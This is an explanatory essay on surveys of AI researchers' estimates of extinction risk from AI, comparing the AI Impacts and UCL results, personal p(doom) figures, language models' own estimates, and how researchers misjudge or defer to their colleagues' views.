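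Officials may have found it easier to defend citing two famous scientists than citing the median guess of several hundred anonymous ones. The figure could still have helped put extinction on the summit's agenda without appearing in a footnote, for instance if a minister had read it in a newspaper.

### Do researchers act on their own odds?

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of disaster from AI, used the 2022 survey to argue that AI researchers do not behave as though they believe their own answers. He already thought catastrophe was very likely for other reasons. Nearly half of the respondents had given at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. In a smaller 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI questions at organisations including OpenAI and DeepMind, 91 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that the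 future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what people intended. Yet Bensinger saw little sign of such concern when researchers discussed the subject in public.

Bensinger's explanation is partly that researchers confuse two kinds of caution. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, about building a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half the expected traffic will come, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Researchers who want to sound sober predict modest effects from AI, as the accountant would, when their decision calls for the engineer's caution. Bensinger also thinks that many are waiting for an unmistakable alarm that will never come, and that each stays calm because the others do.

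One reader replied that many researchers are cautious in another way, because they doubt that abstract arguments can establish much without direct evidence. When a survey asks such a researcher for a probability, she may write 10 percent and still see no reason to change her work until the evidence arrives. She produced the number for the survey and doesn't otherwise hold it as an expectation.

This reply clears the researchers of inconsistency but weakens the survey. If "10 percent" means so little to the person who wrote it, it is poor evidence of what experts believe. Anyone who cites the figure as expert opinion has to accept at least some of Bensinger's complaint.

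But Bensinger's evidence about conduct is thin. He compares one group's anonymous answers with a whole field's public tone, and people can worry privately while staying silent in public, as in Granovetter's model. Respondents' views on priorities did roughly fit the odds they gave. In 2022, 69 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 percent in 2016. A researcher who puts the risk at 10 percent might also reasonably think that resigning wouldn't change it. Testing Bensinger's charge properly would require asking the same people what odds they give and what they have done about the risk.

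The same reader also returned to the question of who had answered the 2021 survey. The reader compared citing it to polling specialists in the philosophy of religion, most of whom believe in God, and reporting that most philosophers do. Bensinger had introduced the figure to start an argument about conduct, but part of the argument that followed was about sampling.

### How p(doom) spread

Surveys report the estimates of a group, but people also wanted to know what particular experts thought. Such a personal estimate is called p(doom), after the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The term began as half-joking shorthand in online discussions of AI risk and became widely known in 2023, when prominent researchers began giving their own numbers publicly. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), describes researchers, policymakers and company leaders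 using it seriously.

It reached a mass audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent. Axios explains that people inside a laboratory can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a safety warning. The article illustrates the outsiders' view with another plane comparison, in which Boeing's head of safety makes the announcement.

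Journalists and campaigners like to list such numbers, often next to a survey result. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book warning about superintelligence, opens with the 48 percent from 2022 and then gives the views of individual scientists. Grey and Segerie start with the mean from the 100-year version of the 2023 question, which they call "extinction risk". Below it they list twelve people, from the investor Marc Andreessen at 0 percent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. They note that many of these people gave no time span and that "doom" can mean different things. The table shows how much the numbers differ in meaning. Those for Hubinger and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, come from Axios, and Hinton's comes from *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025).

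| Whose estimate | Number | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors, general version (2023) | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Any time |
| AI authors, 100-year version (2023) | 14.4% (mean) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Within 100 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | Extinction | Within three decades |
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
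| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Not stated |

Hubinger's estimate of "over 10 percent" covers the next ten years, while Hinton's "10 to 20 percent" covers three decades, so a list that omits the periods makes Hubinger look slightly less worried than Hinton. If the risk is the same in every decade, Hinton's range comes to about 3.5 to 7 percent per decade (for the lower figure, 0.965 × 0.965 × 0.965 is roughly 0.90), and Hubinger's estimate is higher than the top of that range. The assumption is unrealistic, since both men may expect most of the danger in a few critical years, but nobody can compare their numbers without some assumption.

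Amodei's 25 percent could include disasters from which humanity recovers, so it isn't necessarily a higher estimate than Hinton's. These lists also usually include people because they are famous or have said something striking, whereas a survey median reflects the views of thousands of lesser-known researchers too. A list that runs from 0 to 99.9 percent shows that prominent people disagree, but its midpoint isn't a measure of what researchers in general think.

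### Asking language models the same question

The text used to train language models probably includes many of these published estimates. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models from 33 developers the general version of the 2023 question, word for word. He also asked each model for a 90 percent confidence interval for the probability, the most likely of four causes, and a short explanation. He ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort it offers, a total of 3,330 requests that cost about $35.

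The models' median answer was 10 percent, twice the researchers' median. The middle 90 percent of models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, while the middle 90 percent of researchers had ranged from 0 to 70. The standard deviation of the models' answers was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23. Part of this difference arises because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher had answered only once. Based on his reliability figures, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

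Estimates from newer models were closer to one another than those from older models, but not higher. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7 percent at the low end of the price range to 13.2 percent at the high end. More reasoning hardly changed the estimates, though it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. The most likely cause was loss of control over AI in 88 percent of answers and competitive pressure in 10 percent.

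Kauk thinks the 10 percent probably echoes what people have written, as modified by later training, and is unlikely to be an independent judgment. The narrow spread fits this, since models that learn from much the same text should give similar answers. He also searched the explanations for words such as "survey", "poll", "researchers", "experts" and "forecasters", and found that 18 percent of the explanations contained at least one.

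That count is weaker evidence than it looks. It would include an explanation that mentions researchers only to note that they disagree, and the other 82 percent of explanations contained none of the words counted. Kauk did not analyse the models' reasoning, which may have contained more references. A model's explanation also may not reveal what produced its number.

The source of the 10 percent figure is also unclear. A model repeating the January 2024 headlines would have answered 5 percent. Ten percent might come from the New York Times essay, the lower end of Hinton's range or the loss-of-control version of the survey. There are so many published estimates that almost any answer between 5 and 20 percent could be explained as repetition, which makes that explanation hard to refute. Expensive models might give higher estimates because capable systems assess the arguments differently, or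 only because their developers trained them differently. Kauk suggests testing whether the answers persist when developers withhold published estimates from training.

Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk will get similar numbers and may conclude that experts agree. Kauk warns that AI systems could convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. If researchers consult a chatbot before the next survey, its answer could also anchor theirs.

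### What a citation trail shows about influence

The number alone doesn't seem to have been enough to alarm people. The paper was widely covered in the news in 2017, and the number has mostly stayed the same since then, while interest in it has grown. AI Impacts changed the survey's presentation in 2022 by adding direct questions about extinction. But ChatGPT also came out that year, and many journalists were probably looking for a figure to attach to a worry their readers already had. So the citations are at least partly a result of concern about AI, not just a cause of it.

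A result can be cited often without most people having heard of it. According to Axios, millions of people learned in September 2026 that AI researchers estimate the odds of extinction. The New York Times essay was more than three years old by then. A resignation and a statement by one named insider reached people whom the median estimate from thousands of anonymous researchers apparently had not, although AI had also become much more capable in the meantime.

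A citation is better evidence of influence when the work containing it would have been different without the source. The UK government's sentence about 2035 could have stayed the same without the 2022 survey, because it had two other surveys to rely on. The essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin would have needed a different opening, because its image of half a plane's engineers giving a 10 percent chance of a crash depends on the survey's figures. But Harris and Raskin had founded an organisation to campaign about the dangers of technology years earlier, so the survey gave them a better argument for a concern they already had.

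## A rival survey in which 3 percent named existential risk

While the 5 percent figure was spreading, a group at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) report in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that only 3 percent named existential risk. The two figures measure different things, although some commentators present the 3 percent as a rebuttal of the 5 percent. The 3 percent is a share of researchers, while the 5 percent is the probability that the middle researcher gave to extinction or disempowerment.

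### Who answered, and at what rate

The UCL group found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected 43,325 papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in the sections for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. Together, these papers had 165,226 authors. The group randomly picked 99,516 of them and e-mailed them up to three times between 20 June and 22 July 2024, without offering payment.

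AI Impacts invites only authors from six leading venues. This survey covers a broader population, including scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI, and 77 percent worked in universities or research organisations.

Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the questionnaire (7.6 percent) and 5,318 finished it (5.3 percent). The analysis included 4,260 (4.3 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, using a standard formula that includes partly completed questionnaires. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Katja Grace gives the rate as 4 percent and contrasts it with 15 percent for her own 2023 survey.

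Both rates are correct, but Grace's comparison is uneven because her 15 percent includes everyone who answered at least one question. The closest UCL equivalent is 7.6 percent. Among people who reached the end, the rates were 14 percent for AI Impacts and 5.3 percent for UCL. The AI Impacts rate was therefore two to three times UCL's, not nearly four times. About 5 percent of those who began the AI Impacts survey dropped out, compared with 30 percent at UCL.

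Grace also objected that the UCL group had apparently thrown out 20 percent of its completed questionnaires. The analysis does leave out 1,058 of the 5,318. According to the 2026 paper, published about five months after her criticism, the group kept only people who had clicked "yes" on a consent form. The paper also largely answers her complaint that the choice of population wasn't transparent, by setting out the sections, the dates and the random selection.

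Her objection about non-response is harder to answer. AI Impacts paid respondents and compared them with people who had ignored the invitation. The UCL group sent two reminders, and it concedes in its paper that people interested in such questions are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. Fewer than 4 percent of those invited answered the question about their greatest worry. If 10 percent of those who didn't answer would have named existential risk, the true figure would be about 10 percent, triple the published one, though nine in ten researchers would still have named something else.

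### Sorting 3,718 worries

The question drew 3,718 written answers. The group tried sorting them with software, found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand instead. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers, and the team reduced these to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages add up to about 137. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes her summer as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The paper reports no check on whether a second coder would have sorted the answers the same way.

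| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

These are 12 of the 50 categories in the paper's full list, where existential risk ranks sixteenth. Its rank depends partly on how finely the group divided related fears. "Alignment and control", which covers whether AI will follow human values and stay under human control, is a separate category, and so is "disempowerment". The sample answer for "disempowerment" describes humans losing power as AI systems become more capable and general. AI Impacts would count that loss as an existential catastrophe if it were severe and permanent.

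Existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment add up to 12 percent, more than malicious use alone. This is an upper limit, because some answers fall into several of these categories and others may concern everyday systems. Nearly 25 percent of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so worry about what people will do with AI was more common than the first group of concerns, whether or not related categories are combined.

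Some of those answers may be about catastrophes. Karanam notes that few people who wrote about misuse specified what they had in mind. A respondent who wrote that AI is dangerous "in the wrong hands" might have been thinking of engineered viruses or exam cheating.

The answers also varied with what people expected AI to become. The group asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it left undefined, is inevitable. Among those who thought so, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment and 2 percent named hype, compared with 1 percent and 10 percent of those who disagreed. Disagreement about what to worry about is therefore partly disagreement about how capable AI will be.

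### How both figures can be true

Suppose a medical imaging researcher answers both surveys. When AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, she writes 5 percent. When UCL asks what one thing most worries her, she writes "fake videos before elections", because she has already seen some and expects more. Her answers are consistent, because she can think extinction or disempowerment is possible but unlikely and still worry more about a danger that is already here.

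The AI Impacts median and the share of researchers naming existential risk can't be estimated from each other, even roughly. If every researcher gave extinction a 5 percent chance but didn't name existential risk, the median would be 5 percent and the share would be zero. If 3 researchers in 100 thought extinction was nearly certain and the other 97 thought it impossible, the median would be zero and the share would be 3 percent.

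The UCL survey itself gives evidence that a worry can be common even when few people name it first. Respondents could also tick possible harms on a list, and Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) gives the results. Misinformation was the greatest worry in only 8.8 percent of the written answers, but 77 percent of respondents ticked it on the list. Privacy came up in 4 percent of the written answers, while 65 percent ticked the use of personal data without consent.

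AI Impacts asked about concern directly, and its results also suggest that researchers worry more about misinformation than about losing control of AI. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83 percent of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Yet the median probability of extinction or disempowerment in that round was 10 percent, and 46 percent is far more than the 3 percent who named existential risk in the rival survey.

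In a small survey from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers. Most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But 64 percent also found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

The medical-imaging researcher's answers are consistent, but they would puzzle anyone who ranks dangers by expected harm. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from fake videos. Most of her 5 percent may be for outcomes in which humans survive but are disempowered, or for outcomes centuries away. She may also base her worries on what she sees around her rather than on a calculation.

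Or she may not really believe the 5 percent. A reader of Bensinger's essay, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, suspected this of most machine-learning researchers. The UCL result fits that suspicion, since people who seriously believed there was a 5 percent chance of extinction might mention it more often, but it fits the other explanations equally well.

### What a probability hides

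O'Donovan and colleagues object both to the AI Impacts questions and to how people use the answers. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged access to the truth and conceals the uncertainty and variety normal in science. They draw on work in the sociology of technology which holds that the people closest to a technology are less sure about it than those one step removed. They also argue that a question about the probability of extinction leaves no room for other ideas of what counts as a risk.

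The objection about uncertainty is a fair criticism of a headline that gives only a median, but less so of the survey, which also published how widely the answers varied. However, a probability doesn't show how firmly each person holds it, so a considered 5 percent looks the same as an offhand one.

The UCL question also loses information, because it doesn't distinguish a researcher whose second-greatest worry is extinction from one who finds the idea absurd. Its wording, which asks for the "one thing" that "most worries you", probably favours dangers that are familiar and already visible.

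The complaint about framing combines two choices, whether to ask for probabilities and which risks to ask about. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They judged 18 of them more than 10 percent likely to lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if things continued as usual. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, a far lower bar than extinction. Even with practical measures against them, five risks stayed above 10 percent, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. The study shows that a survey can ask for probabilities without focusing on extinction.

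### Three surveys that asked about other things

O'Donovan and colleagues compare their findings with three other surveys, which asked more about the general direction and effects of AI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of its members, and 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly. The doubt about scaling seems slightly at odds with the UCL survey, where 51 percent called AGI inevitable, but people can expect AGI to arrive eventually by some other method.

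The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 people it classed as AI experts and compared their answers with those of American adults. Portfolio reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Both groups still wanted more regulation. UCL's respondents were also more optimistic than the public, with only 9 percent thinking AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a survey of the British public.

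Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8 percent. They grouped the scientists by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI, rather than placing them on a single scale from optimism to pessimism. The largest group, 41 percent, saw a lot of both, compared with 21 percent of the public. Of the scientists, 21 percent were simply positive and about 10 percent were sceptical.

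An ambivalent scientist could tell Pew that AI will benefit the country, tell AI Impacts that it has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, and tell UCL that she worries most about jobs. Researchers' optimism about the likely outcome is therefore weak evidence of how they see the worst one.

### How the 3 percent figure travelled

The UCL group's first report on its survey, *Visions, values, voices* (2025), did not include the 3 percent figure. It came out in March with a summary of 13 findings, none of them about extinction. Tech Brew's article the next month focused on researchers' optimism. It also noted that the group had collected the answers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

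The group probably had not finished sorting the written answers by then. Once it had, the finding about extinction became the most prominent. Karanam's article opens with the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which had come out a month earlier, and calls the survey a "clear corrective" to media hype. The 3 percent is the only numerical result in the abstract of the 2026 paper.

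Karanam also thinks the figure suggests that a way of talking about AI that began in a Silicon Valley niche has become more mainstream, a reading commentators have mostly ignored. She notes that academic and industry researchers named existential risk at equal rates, and that a larger group worried about alignment and control. About 126 people raised existential risk without prompting, more than raised energy use and environmental damage combined.

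The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The survey asked for each person's greatest worry, but the title of Karanam's article is about whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat at all, and it includes the answer "Our survey suggests not". Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) does not say in its headline that the figure refers to greatest worries. The same reading would imply that only 1.3 percent of AI researchers worry about the environment and only 4.5 percent about bias. The article also describes the respondents as the people actually building AI systems, although more than three quarters worked in universities or research organisations.

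According to Intelligibberish, *Nature* covered the 3 percent figure in April 2026 in an article asking whether warnings of AI doom were realistic. By then the survey answers were 21 months old, and AI had become far more capable. In October 2026, Portfolio compared the figure with the AI Impacts results and said it doesn't refute them, because someone can take an extreme risk seriously while worrying more about other problems day to day.

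O'Donovan and colleagues say the answers indicate more broadly that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", a phrase they take from Narayanan and Kapoor, rather than as potential superintelligence. A list of greatest worries is weak evidence for this, because a researcher who expects superintelligence may still worry most about which company will own it. Her answer would be counted under "power concentration".

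## What researchers think their colleagues believe

The AI Impacts and UCL surveys asked researchers what they themselves think. Whether a worried researcher says so in front of colleagues may depend more on what she thinks they believe, and few surveys have asked about that. The most thorough of these is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023), by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, which covers natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, it asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with each of 32 contested statements, and then to estimate how many of their colleagues would.

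The idea came from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who had surveyed their own profession in the same way. In the 2022 preprint of *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael and colleagues quote Bourget and Chalmers's suspicion that a field's received wisdom may rest on "what most people think most people think". Mistakes about what colleagues believe can lead a young researcher to avoid a topic she cares about because she expects reviewers to dismiss it, or lead others to spend pages defending a position that nearly everybody already holds.

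### The 2022 survey of language researchers

The target group was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, a total of 6,323 people. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 belonged to this group, about 5 percent of its members. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists and at a conference rather than drawing a random sample, and promised a $10 donation for each respondent. People living in the United States made up 58 percent of respondents but 35 percent of the field's professional association, and 73 percent of respondents worked in academia.

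For the predictions, respondents chose one of five ranges, from 0–20 percent to 80–100 percent. The averages below treat each range as its midpoint.

| Statement | Average prediction | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| A top-five system of 2030 (by citations) will draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
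| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution | 57% | 73% |
| Understanding AGI should be a significant priority | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |

The survey's largest gap between predicted and actual opinion was on the claim about scaling. Respondents expected the field to be about evenly split, but five in six of those who took a side rejected the claim. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of ever-larger models had misled people about what researchers believed.

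This is the clearest measured case of pluralistic ignorance among AI researchers, though a mild one. A typical sceptic of scaling thought that about half of her colleagues agreed with her, so she had little reason to feel alone. The statement about linguistics and cognitive science is closer to the case of the students who wrongly thought their discomfort with drinking was unusual, because 61 percent of respondents agreed with it but, on average, respondents predicted that only a minority would.

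The survey predates ChatGPT, so its figures are weak evidence of what NLP researchers now think about scaling. A large majority can also be wrong. When Michael and colleagues published the results in 2023, they noted that training on more data had already brought further gains, although the leading models also used new techniques.

### Could the scaling gap be an artefact?

Respondents who have no idea what their colleagues think will probably guess somewhere in the middle range. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses would pull the average prediction towards 50 percent, whatever the true figure. Some of the gap may therefore come from respondents who had no firm belief about their colleagues, rather than a false one. But respondents guessed well below 50 percent on other statements, including those on catastrophe and regulation, so ignorance alone doesn't explain why they predicted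 47 percent agreement on scaling.

Non-response is another possible explanation, because respondents were predicting the views of all 6,323 researchers and only 327 answered the survey. For a prediction of 47 percent to be right about the whole group, about 49 percent of the people who didn't answer would have to believe in scaling, nearly three times the share among respondents. Respondents may have pictured a group with more colleagues from industry, where work is more closely associated with scaling, than the group that answered. That could explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it.

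The objection to the wording is harder to dismiss. The statement that scaling could solve "practically any important" problem is a strong claim, so a respondent could reject it herself but predict her colleagues' answers by estimating how many belonged to the well-known camp that favours scaling. Michael and colleagues reply that vague wording should affect people's answers and their predictions equally, but this is true only if people read the statement the same way both times.

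More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. The 5 percent who were "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, while those who were only "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5 points.

### What they knew about worry over AI

Researchers' average predictions of their colleagues' views on AGI and catastrophe were almost exactly right. The two matches on AGI are weak evidence that researchers knew those views, because someone guessing blindly would also have said about half. The match on catastrophe is better evidence, because 37 percent is well below half.

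In the invented group of 100 researchers, 36 kept quiet about their worry because they thought only 15 percent shared it. By coincidence, 36 percent of the real NLP researchers thought a catastrophe plausible, but the field's average guess of that figure was correct. If worried NLP researchers kept quiet in 2022, it was probably not because the field generally underestimated how many colleagues took catastrophe seriously. Thinking a catastrophe plausible is also weaker than worrying about one. Of all respondents, 23 percent both thought a catastrophe plausible and expected NLP research to do good overall. Others rejected the statement only because they found the comparison with nuclear war too strong.

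An accurate average can also hide large individual errors. Even the most accurate group missed by 18.5 points on a typical prediction, though the width of the ranges explains some of that. Two in five respondents supported regulation, and the average prediction was six points too low, but 31 percent of respondents thought that fewer than one in five colleagues would support it. In Granovetter's model, each person acts on her own guess, so a supporter of regulation in that 31 percent might stay silent even if the average guess is accurate. The published averages don't show whether people who feared a catastrophe made different predictions from people who didn't.

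### Predictions about conscious machines

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) put similar questions to a broader group of AI researchers. In May 2024, they emailed a random selection of authors from leading machine-learning venues, and 582 answered, 6.2 percent of those who received the email. The survey was about whether AI systems will ever have experiences of their own, such as seeing colours or feeling pain.

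Roughly half of the researchers estimated the probability that such a system would exist by 2034. Their median estimate was 25 percent, but they typically guessed that the median among other AI researchers would be 50 percent. The rest named the year by which such a system would have a 50 percent chance of existing. Their median answer was 2050, and their typical guess about their colleagues was also 2050.

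Researchers therefore overestimated their colleagues' expectations by a factor of two or got them exactly right, depending on the form of the question. Dreksler and colleagues say they can't tell whether the error comes from the question format or from a real misperception. A guess of exactly 50 percent looks like what people write when they don't know, and the public's typical guess about AI researchers was also 50 percent. The researchers' guesses also conflict, since one implies that their colleagues see an even chance by 2034 and the other by 2050. People rarely discuss this subject, so researchers may have no settled view of their colleagues' beliefs for a survey to correct.

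In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts estimated what share of citizens would believe that digital minds exist ten years after the first one is created, and predicted their peers' median answer. Experts in AI research and policy predicted a median of 53.9 percent, and the actual median was 57.5 percent. Forecasters and a group of philosophers and scientists also guessed a few points too low, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Experts can evidently predict their peers' answers quite well on some questions, including strange ones.

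### A field that surveys itself

Surveys of people who work on AI safety show that they hold differing views, though outsiders often treat them as a single camp. In August 2020, a team sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a single hostile system quickly taking over the world, many AI systems gradually pushing people out of power, people deliberately misusing AI, and AI making a war between humans worse.

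None of the five scenarios stood out. Their median probabilities were all between 10 and 12.5 percent, while "other scenarios" had a median of 20 percent. Individual respondents' estimates were less even. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more, while 64 percent of respondents gave 10 percent or less to at least three scenarios. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Sixty-nine percent had become less inclined to believe in a sudden takeover by a single system since they entered the field, although writers had examined that scenario most.

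Bensinger's argument about researchers' conduct drew on a survey he ran in May 2021, to which 44 of about 117 people replied. Their median estimate was a 20 percent chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30 percent chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what people intended. Individual answers ranged from around 1 to 99 percent.

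The 2020 team also asked for the overall chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the median was only 10 percent. That question covered more causes than Bensinger's, so the median should have been higher. The difference may be partly due to who took part, since a few people can shift the results in such a small field. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were from his own employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. The five MIRI respondents' median answer to his second question was 70 percent. Bensinger also pointed out that the 2020 team had offered a list with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers look normal.

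In 2017 Bensinger had guessed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10 percent chance to a claim much like the one in his first survey question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description (58 percent) did so. He thought views had probably shifted since 2017, but conceded that the result also cast doubt on his original guess.

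Before he published the answers, Bensinger invited readers to forecast them in *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*. Readers could enter their own probabilities and guess the mean and median. One reader answered the first question with 20 percent, which turned out to be the median, but had guessed that the median would be 10 percent. Another also expected much lower figures than the survey produced. Bensinger had overestimated his colleagues' concern, while these two readers underestimated it, but three people are too few to show a pattern.

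A third reader described how such underestimates could arise. This reader had noticed unintentionally giving unusually low probabilities when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. If many people do this, everyone hears understated numbers and concludes that their colleagues are less worried than they really are. One of the other readers doubted that this was the full explanation, because earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures than Bensinger's.

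*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey by the company AE Studio of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Most did not expect AGI within five years, and most rejected the idea that safety work is incompatible with making AI more capable. They wrongly predicted that the alignment community held the opposite view on both questions. They were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising. Perhaps researchers learn about these preferences by seeing what their colleagues work on, but get their impression of when colleagues expect AGI from the people who talk about it most.

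AE Studio recruited almost all of these people through posts on two online forums, so their answers may not represent the field. Its parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists shows why this matters. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that these respondents predicted their community would favour work on AI risk more than they themselves did. A reader commented that larger surveys show a split, in which the most engaged members put long-term risks first and less engaged members prefer other causes. Respondents guessing what "the community" believed may therefore have been describing its core members correctly, so apparent pluralistic ignorance can be a disagreement about who belongs to the group.

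A related problem arose with a February 2026 survey of 59 people attending a summit for leaders in work on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25 percent, and half of the answers lay between 14 and 50 percent. One critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their outlook, recommended essays by prominent members of the same circle, then polled the guests and announced what leaders in the field agreed on. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which essays got attention, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. But the critic's worry applies well beyond this event, because people who read and talk to each other provide fewer independent opinions than the number of respondents suggests.

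### Whom people follow on timelines

In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke argued that many people could give an AI timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, but few had worked one out for themselves. Clarke suspected that everyone was adjusting their dates in response to everyone else's as if these were independent estimates, when they might all come from the same ten or so people.

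In October 2022, Clarke asked 91 users of two online forums who they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines, and published the results as *Deference on AI timelines* (2023). The two most common answers were "myself", meaning the respondent's own independent impression, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had written a long forecast of when AI would transform the world. Each came up at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

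Even this short list overstates the variety of views. Clarke put Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky in one cluster because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments, and some of the less popular people on the list may have been following the more popular ones.

Fewer respondents than Clarke expected said they deferred to the AI Impacts surveys. Clarke approved, because many researchers in those surveys had given inconsistent answers and forecasting AGI isn't their job. If these forum users are typical, people who think a lot about AI risk were influenced less by a median from hundreds of researchers than by one person's detailed argument.

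But the sample can't establish that. Clarke advertised the survey in a forum post and anyone could answer, so people proud of their independent views may have been especially keen to respond. One reader suspected that some respondents claimed an independent view because it is embarrassing to admit to having none, even anonymously, and suggested that the results show whom people claim to follow. People may also deceive themselves. Another reader observed that when an expert says AI is some years away and gives technical reasons, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are accepting the expert's estimate.

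In a reply to Clarke's 2022 article, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller described a kind of reverse deference, in which some people in AI safety reject whatever well-known sceptics such as Gary Marcus say. If Marcus argues that today's methods can't produce AGI, these people may become more confident that AGI is coming soon.

### Why ten opinions can count as one

Statisticians have a formula for how much double counting matters. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of *r*. If *r* is 0, the errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out in the average. If *r* is 1, everyone makes the same error and averaging achieves nothing. In between, the average is as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

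n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The formula follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to fall from its expected value. If one person's error has variance *v*, the average error of *n* independent people has variance *v*/*n*. If each pair of people's errors has correlation *r*, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, because averaging doesn't cancel the errors they share. The effective number of people is the number of independent opinions whose average would have the same variance.

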